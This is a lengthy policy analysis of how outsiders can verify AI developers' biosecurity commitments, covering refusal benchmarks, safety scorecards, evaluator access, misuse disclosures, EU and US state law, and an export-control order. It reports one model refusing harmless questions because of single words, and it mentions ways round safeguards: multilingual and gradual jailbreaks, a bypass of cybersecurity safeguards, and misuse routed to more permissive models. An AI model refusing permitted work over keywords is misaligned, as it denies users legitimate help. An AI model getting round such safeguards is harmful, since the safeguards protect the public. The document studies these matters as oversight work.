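Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026). Richter, a researcher at Binghamton University, gave the model 21 questions of his own, 11 of which contained a hint of harmful intent. According to his notes, Muse Spark missed the hint in six of the 11. It also blocked some harmless questions, apparently because of single words in them.

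The two results don't contradict each other. Meta's 98% is for requests about bioweapons, while several of Richter's questions had nothing to do with biology and none was openly harmful. His test is also limited because one person both wrote the questions and judged the answers, but it does suggest that a model can refuse nearly all explicit requests and still be poor at noticing intent.

A fair comparison would require the developer and the outsider to use the same questions and scoring. BioTIER makes that possible because SecureBio gives developers access to the full set. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer running all 542 requests on its own model, using a three-model jury and scoring dangerous and harmless requests separately. SecureBio could repeat such a test and publish any difference. But developers who have the questions could train their models to pass,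 so SecureBio has kept some back to detect this.

Companies have responded to criticism of their safeguards mostly by changing them, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's classifier. A company with a low refusal score could also reasonably argue that it relies on monitoring and human review to catch people who misuse its answers, and that a benchmark can't measure either.

### What a test of answers cannot see

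That defence is hard to check. To test one model, SecureBio sent 398 dangerous requests ten times each, or 3,980 in all. If an ordinary customer did this, OpenAI's monitors ought to notice, and its reviewers might suspend the account. BioTIER records only whether the model answered each request, so the score would be the same whether the company closed the account after the twentieth request or never checked it.

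A high score on BioTIER can also overstate a model's safety. A model may refuse every dangerous request made directly in English but comply when the person uses another language or approaches the subject gradually over a long conversation. Marshall and colleagues did not test for either, or for jailbreaks.

The published scores also apply only to the public versions of the models. Through an approved researcher's account, a model should answer the requests in BioTIER's middle group and still refuse those in the first. OpenAI and Anthropic could let SecureBio run the same 542 requests through a trusted account, which would show whether vetted scientists get the help they were promised and whether the most dangerous requests stay blocked.

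Finally, a refusal matters only if the answer would have helped the person asking. SecureBio's scoring counts a wrong answer to a dangerous question against a developer as much as a correct one, and it does not consider whether anyone could have used the answer in a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on the information a person could get from a model.

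Refusals may also provide less protection than they appear to. Scale Labs, a partner in the computer-based study in which novices with models beat experts on some biology tasks, reports that refusals did not appear to make a meaningful difference. The novices worked on simulated problems with earlier models, so the result is weak evidence about the stricter safeguards of 2026. SecureBio plans to grade the quality of models' answers to dangerous requests and to examine what legitimate users lose when a model refuses a harmless request.

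## How do outsiders check whether developers keep their commitments?

Anyone with a customer account can run tests like BioTIER to check what a public model will answer. Outsiders need other evidence to check the many commitments about things customers never see, such as which tests a company runs before release, which scientists it approves for fuller access, and what would make it stop developing a model.

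### Four kinds of evidence

The table starts with the weakest kind of evidence and ends with the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own report, such as a system card | What the company says it did, often in detail that nobody else could give | The company chooses what to include, and outsiders can't check most of it |
| Scores for published documents | Whether a commitment exists, how specific it is, and how it compares with rivals' commitments | A company can write a good policy and not follow it |
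| Outside evaluation with privileged access, such as tests of an unreleased model | Whether the developer's claims about a model hold up | The developer usually controls what evaluators see and what they may publish |
| A record of what happened after a promise | Whether the company did what it said | It takes time to build up, and the result has to be visible |

Suppose a developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release. The developer can report in each model's system card that they did. A reviewer who scores developers' policies can confirm that the promise is in writing and covers every model. The biologists can say how long they had and whether they tested the model without its safeguards. After five releases, anyone can count how often the testing happened, provided someone published a record for each release.

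The order is only a rough guide. A developer's own report is more credible when it includes admissions that embarrass the company. A long record of keeping a commitment proves little if the commitment was too vague to break.

### Scoring the documents

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

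Two of the index's domains are especially relevant to biology, which has no separate grade. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, as well as uplift trials with people, outside testing and rewards for finding jailbreaks. "Safety frameworks" covers how well a company's framework identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, provides for safeguards and assigns responsibility. The institute took these criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

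| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index gave the three leading companies a C+ for risk assessment despite two large gaps. None had run an uplift trial with human participants on the model the index assessed, and the index found no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations. Anthropic had run two controlled trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts worked on a virology protocol, but none for the next version, Opus 4.7.

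A single grade can also hide a weakness in biology. The reviewers praised Meta's framework for describing how people might misuse a model, but found it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Meta still received a C-, so readers who care mainly about biology need to read the comments as well as the grades.

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish, so a company can score well without proving that it does what its documents say. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it difficult to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Companies without a safety framework gained some credit for having signed voluntary commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these commitments as generic.

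The index partly reflects the institute's own priorities. Two of its indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Both can affect a company's overall grade, although they fall outside the two domains closest to biology.

The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5, so the grades cover neither how Anthropic handled that launch nor the changes it made in August.

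Other organisations track the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that four more companies joined the original 16 signatories and that 12 companies have published policies. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test, checking each part of the promise. Just after the deadline, it found that most of the signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part.

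Those results are now mostly out of date, because companies have since published and revised frameworks. But they still show how much a score depends on what is being checked. METR would count a company that published a framework without a clear risk threshold, but the same company would fail the Midas Project's test. Mistral and Zhipu would fail on both measures, since the July 2026 index still listed no framework from either.

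### Three promises and their outcomes

A better way to check a developer is to see later whether it did what it said it would do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given biologists reason to expect fuller access to their models. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it would run wet-lab uplift studies, in which people attempt real laboratory work with and without a model.

| Promise | What the company delivered | What outsiders cannot verify |
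|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025: access for vetted institutions | A special access programme for some existing customers in 2025; GPT-Rosalind for US organisations in April 2026, and worldwide in early June | How many institutions applied, how many OpenAI approved, and how much more the models tell them |
| OpenAI, 2025: wet-lab uplift studies | No randomised uplift trial mentioned between the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 and June 2026 | Whether OpenAI ran studies that it has not published |
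| Anthropic, August 2026: access for biologists | A verification programme with its first participants enrolled | How many took part, how Anthropic chose them, and whether scientists outside the United States are eligible |

OpenAI has largely done what it said about access. It launched GPT-Rosalind ten months after the June 2025 post, and let organisations outside the United States apply nearly a year after the post. Outsiders can't call this late, because OpenAI never gave a date. Whether the company has provided the "maximally helpful models" it described is harder to judge, because outsiders can't compare what approved users get with what OpenAI could have given them.

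The record on uplift studies is much weaker. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial in the materials for GPT-5.5, and no mention of a randomised one since the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI may have run a trial privately, done another kind of laboratory study, or contributed to somebody else's trial. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and the index describes a trial that the Forum coordinated and partly funded. That trial included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its design closely resembles that of the 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues, though the index doesn't say whether they are the same. A shared trial on mid-2025 models would be useful, but it would not cover the stronger models OpenAI has released since.

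Such studies can be slow for good reasons. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, told the Financial Times that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". In the same report, carried by The Irish Times, RAND's Steph Guerra said that studying whether AI can help someone build an influenza virus is often neither possible nor advisable, because the experiment itself could be unsafe. But developers can use harmless stand-in tasks, as Hong and colleagues did, so these difficulties explain a delay better than they explain why OpenAI didn't say that it had postponed the work or decided against it.

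Anthropic moved faster. At an event in June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the sciences would need trusted access programmes and that Anthropic could "piggyback" on the protocols that drug companies already have for dangerous materials. In August, Anthropic offered biologists a verification programme, which reportedly opened in beta in September and has since enrolled participants. Anthropic has therefore acted on its offer, but its announcement does not show how many people have enrolled.

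Outsiders can check promises of access fairly easily, because scientists notice and complain when no programme opens. A promised study is harder to check, because outsiders don't notice its absence in the same way. To make that promise checkable, a developer would have to commit to publishing the study by a certain date, whatever the result.

### When a company changes the promise

A developer can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it before it applies. The most important case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 of February 2026, which dropped the company's original pledge to pause if adequate protections were not ready. Anthropic would now consider pausing, and its decision would depend partly on its competitors.

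Anthropic's old policy would have required it to stop if it had built a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel biological weapon and its safeguards were not ready. The new policy would let it continue in that situation if a rival was close behind.

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped, developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. By June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of pausing if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

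The index's reviewers were unconvinced, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They feared a race to the bottom in which no company stops because each is waiting for the others. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

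Anthropic's argument is strongest when a rival already offers the same dangerous capability, since a pause would then keep little from an attacker. When Anthropic is clearly ahead, a pause could give governments and vaccine developers valuable time. A policy that depends on the size of the lead can therefore make sense. But companies don't know exactly what their rivals have built, and one that wants to continue has an obvious reason to believe they are close. The old pledge was useful because it didn't depend on a company's judgement of its rivals.

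The change also makes compliance harder to assess. Anthropic is not known to have broken the old pledge, but it has withdrawn it, so anyone who compares the company's conduct only with its current policy will find nothing wrong. Anthropic's public log of changes at least lets critics see what it removed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's framework more sharply than any other for backsliding, but they also gave it their highest grade and judged it the most detailed of the nine companies' frameworks, partly because it names a responsible officer and provides for outside reviews.

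### What Anthropic found when it investigated its users

Anthropic has published evidence about another kind of commitment, its rules for users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

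- In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that might help it spread and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.
- Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
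- A customer of a service that resold access to Claude had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.
- A researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs.
- Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme, and asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

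The people involved had got around Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries, and many had hidden their identities. Anthropic banned their accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

Anthropic describes the researchers as working scientists and does not claim that they intended any harm. All five projects could have had a medical purpose. The orthopoxvirus proposal, for example, was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic considers the cases evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do dual-use work, not that Claude is about to enable an attack.

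Anthropic also judged that its help had made a limited difference in the bird flu case. Its classifiers had confined the researcher to two of its weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis, study design and editing. Outsiders would need to read the messages to check this judgment.

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries where the work took place, and many details of the agents and techniques. It said identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is reasonable, particularly if some of the scientists are innocent, but it means independent virologists cannot judge whether the projects were as worrying as Anthropic thought.

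Reuters reported, in a story carried by Business Standard, that the disclosure "met some skepticism", but it didn't name the sceptics or give their reasons. There are at least two reasons for doubt. All the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the company's conclusion suits its existing policies. Anthropic argues from these cases that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through trusted access, with some retention of users' data. It had already introduced both, and customers had objected to the data retention. Anthropic also published the disclosure around the time that Amodei was calling for slower AI development and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

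Anthropic's account is more believable because it includes details about the chikungunya case that a company trying only to look good would have left out. Anthropic admits that the operator regained access within days of the ban. It also admits that the operator then changed its service so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models, that Claude wrote much of the code, and that Claude later helped edit the project's research papers.

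### What a ban proves

The bans show that Anthropic looks for misuse and acts on at least some of what it finds. They are weaker evidence that its enforcement works, since a banned person can open another account. In the bird flu case, the researcher had weeks of help before Anthropic discovered the work.

Anthropic says it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for violating its regional restrictions, not for breaking its rules on biological weapons. Its classifiers had let most of that work through by design, because they mainly target information that would help novices make known weapons. If the same researchers had lived in a country where its services are available, Anthropic might have had no clear rule under which to ban them.

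The report also gives no way to estimate how much Anthropic misses. The five cases it published could be five out of six dangerous projects, which would make its monitoring excellent, or five out of 500, which would make it nearly useless. Anthropic did search 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. That gives some sense of scale, but the search covered only users Anthropic had already connected to those institutions.

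More useful figures would include the usual time between a first suspicious request and a ban, and the share of banned users who return. Anthropic could also let an outside team plant realistic but harmless test accounts and publish how many it catches. None of this would reveal enough about how its detection works to help an attacker.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Evaluators with privileged access can check claims that customers and readers of a system card cannot, but the terms on which they work limit how reliable their findings are. Before release, some developers give them a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

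Future of Life Institute collected the terms for several models from system cards and from the companies' answers to its survey.

| Model | Outside organisations that worked on biology | Fullest access for any outside evaluator | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | SecureBio and CAISI, a US government testing centre | Helpful-only or base model without filters; two to three weeks at most | Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over its system card |
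| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis covered several risks between them, including biology | Model with safety filters off; two to three weeks at most | DeepMind publishes its own summary |
| Meta: Muse Spark | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design | Helpful-only or base model without filters; length not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | None named | Unreleased version, for tests of hacking and alignment; length not stated | Evaluators may publish after Anthropic's review, which can lead to redactions |

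Anthropic named the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside tester for Opus 4.7, but it named no outside tester for biology. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model as part of Anthropic's own process. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 later complained about the same lack of a named outside tester for biology.

In two or three weeks, outside evaluators can ask a model thousands of questions, but they can't run a laboratory trial with novices. They therefore have to rely mostly on computer-based tests whose connection to real laboratory work is in doubt.

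OpenAI also told the institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use had begun. This is compatible with its framework, but it means that a promise to test before release does not cover internal use before release. Meta said that outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use.

The index's reviewers treated payment by developers as a limit on evaluators' independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. OpenAI listed CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR as having no financial ties to it, but did not list SecureBio. Payment alone is a poor reason to dismiss an evaluation, because somebody has to fund the work and financial auditors also take fees from the companies they examine. Developers' control over publication is more worrying, because the public may never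 learn of a serious problem an evaluator finds if the developer refuses permission to publish it.

Confidentiality also applies to people who look for jailbreaks. Anthropic runs a private programme that covers its biology classifiers and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may say publicly only that the programme exists and that they took part.

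SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* criticises outside testing from an evaluator's perspective. It points out that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings.

The scope of an outside evaluation can determine which problems an evaluator finds. If a company asks only whether its model helps novices with known viruses, even an excellent evaluator may never examine whether the model could help experts design a new one. An evaluator who does find a problem has no power to delay the release. The developer can fix the problem, decide that the risk is acceptable, or dispute the finding, often without telling the public which it chose.

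SecureBio wants governments to make independent biological testing a condition of buying a model, and to give some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and address the risks found. SecureBio runs such tests, so it would probably gain work from this proposal. Its description of the problem is still credible, because the terms the companies themselves reported also show uneven access and strong control by developers.

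### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, instead of giving them access to a model for a few weeks before its release. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could check things that outsiders can hardly see now, including whether a company tests a model's biological abilities before its own staff start using it, and whether managers overrule the people who assess the risk. They could also see tests that the company ran but left out of its system card, such as an unpublished uplift study.

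So far these are only pledges, and there is no known public account of embedded evaluators working on biology at either company. The pledges' value will depend on details that the companies control. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss may hesitate to report a broken promise. Working with the company's staff every day would help an evaluator understand what the company is doing, but it could also make the evaluator more sympathetic to them.

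Anthropic and OpenAI could make their pledges checkable by publishing the evaluators' names, their start dates, the meetings and records they can access, and the rules for ending their contracts. Most importantly, the companies could let evaluators state publicly, without prior approval, whether the company has met each commitment in its safety framework. These statements would not need to include dangerous biological information.

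## Which commitments can a government enforce?

OpenAI and Anthropic made their pledges about embedded evaluators voluntarily, and either company could withdraw. A government can make a promise harder to abandon by requiring companies to publish their safety policies and fining those that don't follow them, as California, New York and Illinois have decided to do. The European Union also requires companies to reduce the risk itself. If a developer deletes a promise about biology from its policy, an American state may have nothing left to enforce, but the developer must still reduce the risk under EU law.

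### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

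The details for biology are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess. One is that a model helps somebody carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. For this risk, a signatory must:

- define levels of risk in advance, using measurable capabilities, and decide which levels are acceptable
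- test the model, in most cases with independent outside evaluators
- add safeguards, and hold the model back while the risk is unacceptable
- send a report on the model, normally before release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules
- report serious incidents, within ten days if somebody has died

Companies still choose their own thresholds, but they have to justify them to a regulator that can ask questions.

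The experts who led the drafting of the Code describe it, in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid a fine, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

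By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, Meta had refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed. Mistral has no known public safety framework, but the Code allows a company to give its framework to the AI Office without publishing all of it, so the regulator may have a document that outsiders have never seen.

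Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It can also fine companies for giving false information or refusing access to a model. The Commission is not known to have fined any model developer so far.

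The Commission could make a developer take down the official download of a model's published weights, but a recall would not remove the copies people already had.

The rules may also miss biological AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* argues that the Commission's guidelines contradict the Act's evident concern about biology. The guidelines identify general-purpose models partly by whether they generate language, images or video, and a protein design model such as ESM3 generates none of these. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act's wording ambiguous and concludes that it would be desirable for the developers of ESM3 and similar models to have these duties. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, those developers can reasonably claim that the rules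 don't apply to them.

### GovAI's criticisms

On October 19, 2026, GovAI published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which recommends ways to improve how the EU handles biological risk. It argues that companies still have considerable discretion over how they test for these risks and what they tell the AI Office.

The AI Office can't easily compare companies' evaluations because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, measure uplift against different baselines, so they could report the same uplift even if one company's model were much more dangerous than the other's.

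GovAI also finds that companies mostly evaluate the standard public version of a model and are less consistent about evaluating other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes. This is a serious gap in biology, because testing the public model shows little about what a thief could learn by using a vetted scientist's account.

Finally, the AI Office has limited information about what companies do with worrying findings. After a drop in refusals like the one SecureBio measured in GPT-5.5, a regulator would want to know whether anybody at OpenAI noticed, who decided how to respond, and how quickly.

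GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. It wants companies to:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access
- set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release
- report how well their safeguards work and how well they resist deliberate misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report biological uplift in a standard format

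Commitments that name a specific response to a capability threshold would help enforcement most. If a company promises to screen every request with a biology classifier, a regulator can check whether the classifier is on, whereas a promise of "appropriate" safeguards leaves the regulator to argue about what was appropriate. A named response can become outdated, so companies would need a way to replace it with something better.

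A standard format is useful only if people know how to interpret the results. In June, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* pointed out that there was no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. Companies could therefore report comparable figures before anyone knows which figure is good enough.

The AI Office is also paying for its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so it has a stake in how much evaluation the EU requires. GovAI's criticisms are still persuasive, because the problems it describes appear in the companies' own documents.

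### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share much of their wording. Their main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and biological models such as Evo 2 fall far below it.

These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The term includes a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook, so a developer can't defend an answer only by showing that a rival's chatbot also gives it.

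| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same subjects | As in California |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
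| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same as New York |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. California's attorney general is not known to have sued a developer under SB 53, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect.

The Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) makes a developer liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This turns a voluntary statement into a legal duty, although the developer still decides most of what that duty requires. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to include any particular threshold or safeguard.

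A developer can also change its framework without the state's permission, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and give a reason. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published and justified it.

Policy posts, such as OpenAI's from June 2025, are outside the framework, but a developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A company could break this rule by claiming to monitor every product when it knew it didn't, but could not easily break it by saying only that it hoped to. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

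California's legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030.

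New York took a similar approach. The final version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), this office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information about biological safeguards without new legislation.

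Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the most significant difference between the three laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no notes.

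The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. This is a large improvement on voluntary evaluation, where evaluators often need the developer's approval to publish anything. But the developer makes the redactions, and it could remove the details of a biological safeguard on grounds of public safety, sometimes rightly.

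The audit also covers compliance, not whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass.

All three laws depend on what Congress does, since a federal law could replace them.

### The order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government can also act against a model regardless of what its developer has promised. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed letter". The department can use such a letter to require a single company to get a licence for a particular export, without the long process of writing a general rule.

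Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes export controls on AI models and access to them as unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either of two models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers.

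The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* explains that these safeguards limited certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

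Biologists lost access to the models because the order applied to everything the models could do. The publicly reported reasons for the order did not include biology. It may still have played some part, since the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it, but there is no public evidence that it did.

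The government first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

The order shows that the government can stop access to a hosted model within hours, which would be valuable if a model were about to help somebody make a biological weapon. But such an order is a poor way to enforce a biosecurity statement. The government didn't have to identify a broken promise or publish its evidence, and a company that had kept every commitment could have received the same order. Other developers also couldn't learn from it what to do differently.

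In September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Illinois law covers some similar subjects, but the accord is voluntary, and no authority can fine a company for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A signatory might still break California's rule against misleading statements if it falsely claimed that an outside auditor had checked how it manages catastrophic risk.

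### An invented case: a safeguard left switched off

Suppose that in 2028 a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue sells a powerful model in the EU and all three states. The developer's published framework promises that a classifier will screen every customer's requests for help with biological weapons. To win a contract, a sales manager has the classifier switched off for 40 business customers, and it stays off for six months. Nobody misuses the model and nobody is hurt.

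The developer probably wouldn't have to report this as an incident. Nearly all the states' definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, and the EU's rules on serious incidents also concern harm. If the developer had signed the EU's Code, it would have to update its report to the AI Office once it had reason to think the missing classifier undermined its case for safety. That depends on the safety staff finding out what the sales manager did.

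An employee might report a violation to the authorities. Under SB 53, a developer can't punish staff responsible for managing these risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause. An engineer who only sets up customer accounts may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect her. A contractor would have less protection.

| Authority | How it could learn of the gap | What evidence it could demand | What it could do |
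|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The developer's updated report, a complaint, or its own tests | Documents and access to the model | Order a repair, restrict the model, and impose a fine of up to 3% of turnover, or $600 million |
| California's attorney general | A whistleblower or a member of the public | Whatever ordinary investigations and lawsuits allow | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
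| New York's AI office and attorney general | A whistleblower, a member of the public, or any new reports the office requires | Information required by the office's rules, and whatever a lawsuit allows | Sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| Illinois's attorney general | The annual audit, or a whistleblower | The redacted audit report, and whatever a lawsuit allows | The same as New York |
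| US Commerce Department | Its own intelligence, or a tip | No routine right to check the developer's safeguards | Require a licence for foreign users |

The Commission has the strongest powers, but it might never think to use them. If its staff tested the model through an ordinary account, the classifier would be on, so the model would pass. They would have to examine the settings for individual customers.

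The Illinois auditor is the most likely to find the gap, because an audit must happen every year even if nobody suspects anything. An auditor who only read the policy and interviewed the safety team might still find nothing, but comparing the customer list with the classifier's records would expose all 40 exceptions.

The states' penalties are small for this company, which earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. SB 53 doesn't specify whether 40 unprotected customers count as one violation or 40, so the maximum could be $1 million or $40 million. Even $40 million might be less than the contract was worth, although a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

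The case becomes much harder if the 40 customers are vetted laboratories. The developer could argue that it had switched off the classifier deliberately, under a trusted access programme. This would still be a breach if the framework promised screening for "every customer", but it might not be if the framework promised screening only for "general users". The regulator would then have to ask whether the developer had ever assessed the risk of giving these laboratories an unscreened model, which is the assessment GovAI wants companies to make.

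### Does liability lead to vaguer promises?

The developer in this example is in trouble largely because it made a precise promise. If it had written that it "applies appropriate safeguards to biological risk", a state attorney general would have had to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate. A company's lawyers could respond by removing every precise promise from the framework. The law would then have made the published statements worse, because researchers and journalists would have less to check.

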